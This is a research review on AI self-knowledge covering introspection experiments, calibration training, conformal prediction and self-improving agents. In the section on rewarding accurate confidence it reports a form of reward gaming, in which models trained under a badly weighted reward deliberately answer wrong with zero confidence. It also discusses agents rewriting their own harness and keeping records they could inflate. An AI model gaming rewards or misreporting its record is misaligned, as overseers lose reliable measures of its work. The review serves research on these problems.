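A model might try to find out which subjects it is good at by testing itself on sample questions. Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar: they had GPT-5.5 write stand-in questions from the descriptions and measured how models did on them. On Capability, the results had a correlation of +0.01 with the models' accuracy on the real questions, so a model that relied on questions like these would have learned almost nothing about its relative strengths. The stand-ins may have differed too little in difficulty from one subject to the next.

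### Training a model on its own record

If models do not know their own behaviour, developers could try to teach it to them. Blandfort and Pawar further trained (fine-tuned) four models on records of each model's measured behaviour. The models learned to predict the records, but the training also changed how they behaved. A fine-tuned model could therefore accurately describe how it behaved before the training.

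Suppose a model has weights $\theta_0$ and behaviour $b(\theta_0)$. Training it on a record of that behaviour produces new weights $\theta_1$ and new self-descriptions $s(\theta_1)$. If the training works, then

$$s(\theta_1) \approx b(\theta_0),$$

but for the model to know itself, $s(\theta_1)$ has to match $b(\theta_1)$. One could measure the new behaviour and train again, but this would succeed only if each round changed the behaviour less than the last. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the aim is a set of weights whose self-description matches the behaviour that those same weights produce.

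The gains were also narrow. Models trained to state their rate for a whole condition got better at that, but not at predicting their rate from the exact questions. Models trained to predict their response to a single prompt improved at that task, but not at describing their general tendencies.

Blandfort and Pawar's suggested explanation is that when a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains whatever will determine its response, so training can teach it to report some of that before it responds. No single moment of activity contains a rate over hundreds of prompts, so training can only make the model memorise the figure, which goes out of date when the behaviour changes. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it by examining the models' internal activity.

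### Models that do not know which model they are

Some quick experiments from December 2026 suggest that current frontier models lack basic information about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. He left out the developer's hidden instructions, which tell the model its name in a normal chat product. The models could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, for instance) or their tier, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

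He also asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to measure language models' overall capability. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of the index, and Haiku is Anthropic's lowest tier.

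The models barely changed their estimates when Variengien gave them web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that. This inference is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of the AI industry, and a weak model released on the same day could make it equally well.

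Variengien suggests that text about earlier models shapes a model's picture of itself more than its own behaviour does. Developers train these models on millions of attempts at hard tasks, yet the models seem to retain no record of how well they did. This is plausible because training a model to succeed does not require it to track how often it succeeds.

An outdated picture of AI would also explain why the estimates are too low. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led its index for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. A model that bases its estimates on a typical leading system from its training data is therefore describing a system that newer ones have overtaken.

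### Low self-estimates and overconfidence on tasks

These low estimates are compatible with the overconfidence that agents show about particular tasks, because an index score compares a model with other models, while a chance of success compares it with a task. A strong student may think she is average in her class and still expect 90% on an exam where the whole class will score 50%. Even the highest-ranked models can fall short on a task. Hong reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index.

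Models may make both errors because they underestimate how difficult tasks are for AI systems in general, though this is conjecture. A model could then picture itself as an older system and still expect to succeed, because it would expect the older system to succeed too. One could test this by asking a model to estimate how well it and a named older model would do on the same tasks, then having both models try them. If the explanation is right, the two estimates should be similar and both too high.

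Another possibility is that the two answers come from different sources. A model's answer about its index score may come from training text about AI models, while its estimate for a task may reflect how manageable the task looks or a tendency to sound confident. That tendency need not make every estimate too high, since GPT-5.2's forecasts were low on the easier programming tasks.

The failure to learn from self-testing also contrasts with experiments by Barkan and colleagues and by Kim and Moon, where some models made better decisions or predictions after the researchers marked their work. Variengien's models had to choose the tests, judge the results and work out what they implied about their overall level, and any of those steps could have gone wrong. He presents his findings as quick experimental results, so they are stronger evidence that these models lack a ready answer than that they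 could not find one.

### Evidence for privileged access

Some researchers think a model has privileged access to itself, meaning it can learn things about itself that an outsider with the same information could not. Binder, Chua and colleagues made an early case for this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a response would favour a short-term or a long-term option. As a control, they trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second model predicted them, which they took as evidence of introspection. The method worked only on simple tasks.

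Blandfort and Pawar think their comparison with the average behaviour of other models is a stricter control than a second model trained on a limited set of records, which may have seen too few of them. The studies also differ in scope, since Binder and colleagues asked about the response to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many. Both results could be correct if models can learn to predict a response they are about to give but have no access to their general habits.

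The best-known evidence for introspection comes from experiments in which Lindsey planted concepts in Claude models. He found the pattern for "all caps" by recording a model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters and subtracting its activity on a control text. He told the model he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

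In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the injection. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best place in the network and at the best strength. Other models did so less often.

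Another of his experiments tested whether models use such access without being told to introspect. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activity to determine whether the word was its own.

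Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate and must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different description. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely express it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may reply "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word. Asking whether it notices anything unusual is a better test, since a tendency to say "love" does not produce a "yes". Lindsey says that his evidence for the fourth condition is only indirect.

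### The dispute over concept injection

Injecting a pattern into a model disturbs the network, which might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether it detects an injected thought. *Introspection or entropy?*, an essay on open models, tests this by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection. If "yes" becomes more likely on those too, the model's "yes" about injected thoughts is not evidence of introspection. The essay concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

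Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to separate introspection from a general ability to notice that something is odd. They found that models could not reliably tell whether their internal states or their input had been tampered with. A model that detects tampering with its internal states may therefore be noticing an anomaly without knowing that it lies in its own processing. They also re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to that activity.

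Evidence also suggests that the usual tests miss some of what a model detects. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a conversation with a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI systems, the model detected 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

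Kulveit also measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts he had planted. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of information. The answers carried 0.61 bits with the ordinary prompt and 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum, with the informative one. If the model had detected only that something was unusual, its answers would have carried no information about which concept was planted, so it was responding to the content of the injection. This doesn't show introspection, because a planted concept could make related words more likely, just as mentioning it in the conversation would.

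The denials are not reliable evidence either. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found that adding the formatting that marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin made eight small open models more likely to produce disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and less likely to use phrases such as "I feel". In three of the models, he also found a pattern of internal activity that produced the disclaimers even without the formatting. What a model says about itself therefore depends partly on how developers have set it up as an assistant. Lindsey saw a related effect in some older Claude models, which did better on his tests in versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests.

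In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research, repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, and tested how far explanations other than introspection could account for the results. He calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that the case for introspection is weaker because other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. He does not consider the question settled. The most promising candidates are private models, whose internal activity only their developers can alter, so he thinks it is up to researchers with that access to show that their models differ from the open ones.

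A simple bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain Lindsey's results, because the models had to name the injected concept as well as detect it, and they reported nothing in trials where no concept was injected. These controls do not rule out that the models detected an anomaly and then named whatever word the injection had made most likely.

### Internal states and competence

Even good introspection would not show a model whether it is competent, because competence depends on the world as well as on the model. Suppose a model confidently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and can read its own internal states perfectly. It would correctly report that it is confident, but its answer would still be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar make the same point about their Capability evaluation, where to predict its score, a model needs both the right answers and its own responses.

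The ability Binder and colleagues reported has the same limit. A model may be able to predict its answer to a question but not whether that answer is right. However, it could predict that it would answer differently if the question were reworded, and lower its confidence.

Introspection could help more where internal states are related to success. The familiarity signal that suppresses refusals in Claude is one such state, and Mammen and colleagues found others by training classifiers on agents' internal activity. A model that could report these states accurately could better estimate its chance of success on a particular question or task. It would still need results from past attempts to learn how often it succeeds when a signal is present, for example that its answers are right 70% of the time at a given level of familiarity.

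Concept injection tests a narrower skill. The sceptical explanation is that the model notices its processing is unusual, whatever the cause, and this ability may be more useful for judging competence. A model that has it might also notice when a task is unlike those in its training, and could then decline the task or double-check its work. Singh and colleagues count such an ability against introspection, but it would still be useful. Researchers don't yet know whether models that detect injected concepts are also better at recognising unfamiliar tasks, but they could test this directly on open models.

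None of these abilities would let a model know the scope of its competence. If Blandfort and Pawar are right that no single moment of a network's activity contains its success rate over many tasks, even a model with perfect access to its current state could not find that rate there. It would have to learn the rate from a record of results, as an outsider would. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model able to look up its own record could describe itself accurately without introspection. The record would have to be recent, because even training meant to teach a model about itself can make the record out of date, as happened with their fine-tuned models.

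## Can a system be trained or built to know its limits?

Training can make a language model much better at predicting which questions it will get right, and engineers can build external monitors that measure how often it is right. Both work best on tasks like those used for the training or measurement. Both can also become inaccurate when the system changes itself, because they are based on how it performed before the change.

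### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how accurately they would answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers then tested the models on topics excluded from training. The average correlation between the models' stated estimates and their actual accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after.

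Part of the gain may come from how the researchers collected the estimates. The untrained models stated a percentage in words, while a probe read the trained models' estimates from their internal activity. The training also left the adapted copies unable to answer questions, so each copy in effect forecasts the original model's results. Because the training doesn't alter the original, this avoids the problem Blandfort and Pawar met when they fine-tuned models on the models' own records.

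Yax and colleagues wanted to know what the copies had learned, so they compared the estimates with two properties of the original model's answers. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency measures how far it concentrates its probability on a few options, whether or not they are correct. If there are $M$ options and the model gives option $j$ the probability $p_j$, then

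$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all the probability.

One of the paper's sample questions is 48,213 × 87, with the options 4,134,231, 4,194,531, 4,194,831 and 4,164,531. The second is correct. If a model gives 97% to the third option and 1% to each of the others, the entropy is about 0.168. Since $\log 4$ is about 1.386, the consistency is $1 - 0.168/1.386$, or 0.88.

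| Original model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A confidence estimate based on how consistently a model gives the same answer can show when the model is guessing, but it rates a repeated mistake as highly as a correct answer.

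The trained copies made this error on unfamiliar questions. After training on medical questions, the copy of Qwen3.5-9B gave estimates for new medical topics that correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It gave high estimates to many questions that the original model almost always got wrong. On arithmetic, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when copies trained on arithmetic were given academic or medical questions, their estimates again followed consistency. In general, the less a test question resembled the training questions, the more closely the estimates followed consistency.

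Yax and colleagues attribute this to a model having direct access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth, and it may hold false beliefs as firmly as true ones. The copies learned early in training to use consistency, which is available for any question. Learning where the model is accurate requires answers marked right or wrong, much as it would for an outside observer, and what the copies learned from these applied only to similar questions.

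The near-perfect result on arithmetic may come from the copy's skill at arithmetic rather than from greater self-knowledge. All the test questions multiplied a number by a single digit, so knowing only that the model is weak at such problems would give every question the same estimate. The copy had trained on 108,000 other problems and may have become better at arithmetic than the original model. That would be useful because it would let the copy spot the original's mistakes.

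### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to give accurate confidence while it learns to solve problems. Reinforcement learning for mathematics and similar tasks usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from this reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, the reward is

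$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

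This depends on how the reward weights correctness against the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained this way fell to almost zero accuracy. If the reward includes correctness but doubles the weight of the Brier term, the best expected reward for a genuine attempt is $p(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. On questions about a set of documents with some sources removed, this reward cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones.

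Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and for many questions they removed one or both paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that was right 63.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR produced a model that was right 62.1% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.03. RLCR also improved discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34.

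The gains were smaller on six other sets of questions. The calibration error there was 0.21, well below the 0.46 from ordinary reinforcement learning but still large. The model could also be highly confident in answers that contradicted each other.

Researchers disagree about how much this training reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a model trained with RLCR solved 32.8% of the problems in one mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% after ordinary training. The average difference over five mathematics tests was only about one percentage point. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that would raise its accuracy conflict with those that would improve its calibration. Their alternative rewards the reasoning and answer only for being right, and the stated confidence only for being accurate. A model trained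 this way solved 41.6% of the competition problems, and its average calibration error over the five tests was 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had models state their confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answers. The reward penalised any gap between the two confidence levels when the answer was right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer was wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on six other sets of questions covering science, general knowledge and multi-step reasoning.

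| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Outside mathematics, RL-ARC halved the original model's calibration error but barely improved its discrimination. The older Qwen2.5-7B did worse, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the non-mathematical questions and a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always giving 50% confidence. On unfamiliar questions, these rewards therefore seem mainly to make a model less confident, with much less effect on its ability to tell which answers to doubt.

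All these models state their confidence after working out an answer, so the results do not show that they could predict their success in advance.

### Declining to answer and giving several answers

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and add a mechanism around it to account for its limits. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold. If forecaster C from the earlier example attempts only the 40 tasks where it rates its chance of success highest, its failure rate falls from 65% to 30%. A risk–coverage curve plots the failure rate against the share of tasks attempted at every possible threshold, so a user can choose an acceptable balance between the two.

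This is harder to apply to agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may need to hand over its work partway through a task, when partial progress affects the decision. Accurate confidence in each step also doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed about 60% of the time if errors are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95% depending on how often errors occur together.

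Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a set of calibration questions with known answers that the developers did not use for training. For each one, they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model gave the truth little weight. To get a guarantee of $1-\alpha$ from $n$ questions, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

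$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.90, and the developers want an 80% guarantee. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth score is 0.58. The system keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.58, or 42%. If the model gives the four options of a new question 48%, 44%, 5% and 3%, the system returns the first two, and a user can see that the model did not clearly favor one answer. If the model gives one option 91%, the system returns only that one.

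The guarantee holds because the right answer to the new question also has a score. If the question comes from the same source as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the sets larger and less useful.

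The number of calibration questions, $n$, limits how strong the guarantee can be. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), no finite set of answers is valid when the allowed error rate, $\alpha$, is below $1/(n+1)$. So nine questions can support at most a 90% guarantee, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 questions.

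The guarantee also holds only on average. A system could include the right answer every time on easy questions and half the time on hard ones, and if a fifth of the questions were hard, it would still meet a 90% guarantee. The method also does not detect confident mistakes. For the multiplication above, a threshold of 0.42 would leave only the wrong answer, 4,194,831, in the set. Conformal prediction limits how often the set omits the right answer, but it cannot identify which questions are affected.

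### Robots that assess their own competence

Robotics researchers have tried to build self-assessment into the software that plans a robot's actions. Israelsen and colleagues' framework, factorised machine self-confidence, breaks a robot's confidence into five factors. For a delivery robot, outcome assessment estimates the chance of a good enough delivery, assuming the robot's model of the world is correct. Model quality rates how well that model matches reality, and solver quality rates how well the planning software can handle the task. Alignment quality concerns whether the robot's goal matches what the user wants, and past experience covers the robot's record on earlier tasks.

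Separate ratings can show why confidence is low. A robot with an old map needs a new map, while one with a weak planner needs better software or more time to plan. A system redesigning itself would need this kind of diagnosis. However, Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality. The other three factors are harder to assess because they require information from the world, the user or past results that the robot's model of the task does not contain. The framework also assumes an agent that plans with explicit probabilities and goals, which a language model normally lacks.

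An assessment made before a task can go out of date while a robot is working. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a DARPA-funded study, describes a simulated robot that compares what it sees with what its model predicted. The robot measures surprise by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one it observed. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% of one, 7% of two, 2.5% of three and 0.5% of four. If the robot sees one crater, the total is 10%. If it sees three, the total is 0.5%, which is below the study's limit of 5%, so the robot simulates the rest of the journey again and revises its confidence.

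When the researchers moved the obstacles during the journey, a robot that reassessed its chances and could choose a new destination completed significantly more of its 100 deliveries than one that assessed them only at the start. When the obstacles stayed in place, the two did equally well. The test favoured the method, though, because the robot's simulator had the correct rules of movement and only its map was wrong. If the simulator were wrong about how wheels behave in dust, the robot could detect an unexpected event and still make a bad new forecast. It would also miss any change in conditions it did not monitor.

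A record of successes and failures doesn't require a model of the world. Chengshuai Yang's *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes keeping such a record outside the language model. Estimates of what the agent can do would come from test results and completed tasks. The model could read and summarise the record, but only separate software could write the authoritative entries, so the model couldn't inflate its own record. Each entry would belong to a particular version of the agent. Yang offers no experiments to support the proposal, but the studies in which models did better after seeing their marked results suggest that such a record would help.

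Predicting a system's success from its past results still requires someone to decide which past tasks resemble the next one. A record of 100 small programs repaired without a failure is little evidence that the system can repair a large one. Even if the next task is of exactly the same kind, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Why old measurements fail after self-modification

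All these methods rely on new tasks resembling the earlier ones and on the system staying the same. Developers can sometimes correct for a change in the tasks, for example by giving hard calibration questions twice the weight if hard questions become twice as common. Reweighting doesn't work for a kind of task that was missing from the calibration set.

A change in the system causes a different problem, which the example with nine calibration questions makes clear:

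1. The developers run version 1 of a system on the nine questions, record its scores and set the threshold at 0.58.
2. Version 1 then answers a tenth question. Its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking because the same system produced all ten scores. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on groups of language models that reason together, makes this condition explicit by requiring a single fixed scoring procedure.
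3. The system rewrites its instructions or retrains its weights, and becomes version 2. The next score comes from version 2, while the nine calibration scores still come from version 1.
4. There is no longer any reason to expect the new score to take each place equally often. The threshold may now be too strict or too loose, and the old scores cannot show which, because version 2 did not produce them.

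The guarantee can fail even if the change made the system more accurate. Suppose version 1's first choice is right on 65 of 100 questions, and its set contains the right answer on 15 more, for a total of 80. Version 2's first choice is right on 75, but it is very confident in its mistakes, so its other 25 sets each contain a single wrong answer. Accuracy has risen by ten points, but the share of sets that contain the right answer has fallen from 80% to 75%.

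A model's scores can also shift without any change to its weights. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that when models saw other models agree on a wrong answer, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74% on the same questions. Methods that correct for a change in the questions did not solve the problem.

Other methods have the same problem. A risk–coverage curve and a record of past tasks both describe the version of the model that produced the results. Yax and colleagues trained copies of a model to forecast the original's results, and those copies would need retraining if the original changed. Calibration rewards avoid this problem while training continues, because they are based on the current model's answers in each round. When Ma and colleagues instead trained a model's confidence on answers that the current version had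 not produced, the average calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.223, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%.

Some old results may still apply after a small change. If an agent edits only the tool it uses to read spreadsheets, its record on other tasks is probably still a good guide. But deciding which results still apply requires predicting what the edit affected, and a wrong prediction would go unnoticed until new results came in.

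### What measuring again would cost

When a system modifies itself, its calibration scores go out of date, but the calibration questions and their answers can still be valid. *Multimodal Learning on Low-Quality Data with Conformal Predictive Self-Calibration* (2026) describes a training method that recalculates the threshold and every calibration example's score each time the model's weights change. Recalculating takes little compute when the questions are short and have known answers.

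It costs much more for agents. To estimate a success rate $p$ to within a margin $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

tasks. If the success rate is near 50%, a margin of five percentage points requires about 385 tasks. If each task takes an hour, that is 385 hours of work for every new version. It gives only one overall rate, and a separate rate for each of ten kinds of work would take ten times as long. If people have to mark the results, they must do so again for each version.

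The system also needs to test a change on new tasks if it used the old ones to choose that change. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes the general problem as using limited evidence to choose among options for a learner. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and tries 20 changes, none of which makes any difference. If it tests each one on 100 tasks, the best change will appear to raise its success rate to about 59%, purely by luck. The agent would have to test that change on new tasks to find out that it hadn't helped.

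Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse agents that rewrite their instructions, code and tools but keep the same language model. They show that the reference data need refreshing after each adopted change. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the overall gain that comes from tasks it used to fail, and $\delta$ a limit on the average change, up or down, on tasks it used to complete. Then

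$$\text{overall gain} \;\geq\; L - (1-Z)\,\delta.$$

If an agent fails 40% of its tasks and $L$ and $\delta$ are both 5 points, the change improves the agent by at least 2 points. But the agent has only estimates of these quantities. Under their rule for accepting changes, if each estimate could be off by one point, the guaranteed gain shrinks to about 0.3 points. If each could be off by two points, no gain is guaranteed and the agent rejects the change, even though it may be a real improvement. Measuring a simple success rate to within two points takes about 2,400 tasks, and narrowing that to one point takes about 9,600.

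As an agent gets better, it tends to need more tasks to test each change, because the remaining gains are smaller and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Testing many changes also raises the number needed for each one. To keep the chance of any error at 5% over 100 changes, an agent could allow each change a 0.05% chance of error, which requires about three times as many tasks per change as a single test at 5%.

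An agent's record of improving itself can go out of date too. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an agent's first change to itself succeeds but leaves the agent unable to produce another that meets the requirements for improvement. Measurements made before the first change would not have predicted this.

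## Does improving oneself require knowing one's limits?

A system can improve itself without an internal model of its limits if something reliable measures whether its changes help. Critics who think such a model is necessary rarely set out their argument in full, but it would run roughly as follows:

1. A system improves itself only if it finds changes that raise its performance and keeps them.
2. To find such changes, it must know where and why it fails.
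3. To keep the right ones, it must be able to tell whether a change has helped.
4. It can know these things only if it has an internal model of the scope of its own competence.
5. Current AI systems have no such model.
6. Therefore, current AI systems cannot improve themselves.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The experiments on self-knowledge are relevant only to premise 5, which is too strong as stated. Models have some usable signals about what they can do, though they seem to lack accurate knowledge of where their abilities end.

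The argument would have other problems even if premise 5 were true. Trial and error can find improvements without a diagnosis, contrary to premise 2, and a system can learn where it fails from a file of test results, contrary to premise 4. Premise 3 is much harder to deny, because a system that cannot tell good changes from bad ones will keep both.

### One cycle of self-improvement

Suppose a coding agent completes 60 of 100 test repairs and is allowed to edit its own harness (the instructions and tools around its language model).

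| Step | In the example | How self-knowledge could help | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness | Most failed repairs involve several files | The agent could name the weakness without a test | A log of failures, sorted by type |
| Propose a change | Add a tool that lists every file using a given function | The agent would know why it fails, and so what to fix | General knowledge of what helps coding agents, or random variation |
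| Predict the effect | Expect ten more successes | The agent could skip changes that are unlikely to help | Testing every change |
| Test the change | Attempt 100 new repairs | The agent could grade its own work | A test suite, a proof checker or a person |
| Keep or discard it | Keep the tool after 75 successes | The agent could judge whether the gain will last on other tasks | A fixed rule about how large a gain must be |

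Each replacement has a drawback. A log shows weaknesses only in the kinds of task it includes, and testing every change takes a lot of computing power.

An agent may not need to know anything about itself to propose a change. If it has read that coding agents often lose track of files, it can try a tool meant to prevent this without knowing whether it has the problem itself. Self-knowledge matters more when the agent tests the change, if no outside verifier exists. A test suite can show that a program works, but nothing comparable can show that an essay is insightful, so an agent trying to improve its essays may have to rely on its own judgement or a person's.

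### Seed AI and self-understanding

Early writers on self-improving machines expected improvement and self-knowledge to go together. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1966 predicted a rapid evolutionary process in which a machine improves "both itself and its model of itself".

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) made this connection part of his definition of "seed AI", a system built to understand its own design, rewrite itself and keep getting better at doing so. At the lowest stage, a program can make code run faster without changing what the code does. At the highest, it can connect a general idea of intelligence to its own observed thinking and then to its source code, and so invent a new process that makes it more intelligent.

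Yudkowsky thought a system that understands its own design could work on the parts of itself that do the improving. He contrasted this strongly self-improving process, in which the improver gets better, with a weakly self-improving one, in which the improver stays the same and works on a growing body of material. Human culture grew in the second way, since each piece of knowledge made others easier to acquire while the brain stayed much the same.

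However, understanding a design is different from knowing one's limits. An engineer may have complete drawings of a pump and not know how often it fails, while its operator knows the failure rate from a logbook without having seen the drawings. The difference is wider for language models, because their abilities lie mostly in their weights. An agent could understand every line of its harness and still not know why its weights make it fail at a task.

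Yudkowsky's account also allows for outside measurement. He expected an early seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using clear measures of success supplied by its programmers. He described how an imaginary AI called Aisa might model itself. Aisa records when it uses each of its rules of thumb and what happens, then uses these records to predict how the rules will work in future. If it finds that giving more computing power to one process produces useful ideas in certain situations, it does so whenever those situations arise. A log and some statistics could supply most of this self-model.

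Yudkowsky (2006) wrote four years later, in a mailing-list post titled *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, that many of his opinions had changed since the paper. In any case, a definition of seed AI cannot show that other kinds of system will not improve.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter condition. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

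The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and the rewards it is trying to collect. Its utility at time $t$ is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life,

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$ and $T$ is the last step. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

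$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the current program and go on searching}).$$

When Schmidhuber's Gödel machine finds a proof that a rewrite would be useful, it runs the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs. The value of keeping the current program includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine will not accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms, resources and goal.

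A Gödel machine has a complete description of its own initial code, but that description does not directly show the scope of its competence, including which useful rewrites it will manage to prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. Suppose a Gödel machine that handles customer service would do better if it gave shorter replies. It will never make this change unless its axioms imply something about how customers react, even though a week's trial might show that shorter replies work better.

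The proofs are also only as reliable as their assumptions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such agents must assume some probabilities about their environment, so their proofs about it are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Yampolskiy considers an exhaustive search for provable improvements infeasible in practice, and describes as an alternative a system with enough scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement.

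The Gödel machine therefore supports premise 3, that a system must be able to tell whether a change helps, much more than it supports the need for a model of one's limits. Its searcher can propose rewrites without any insight because the proof rules prevent it from adding a false theorem.

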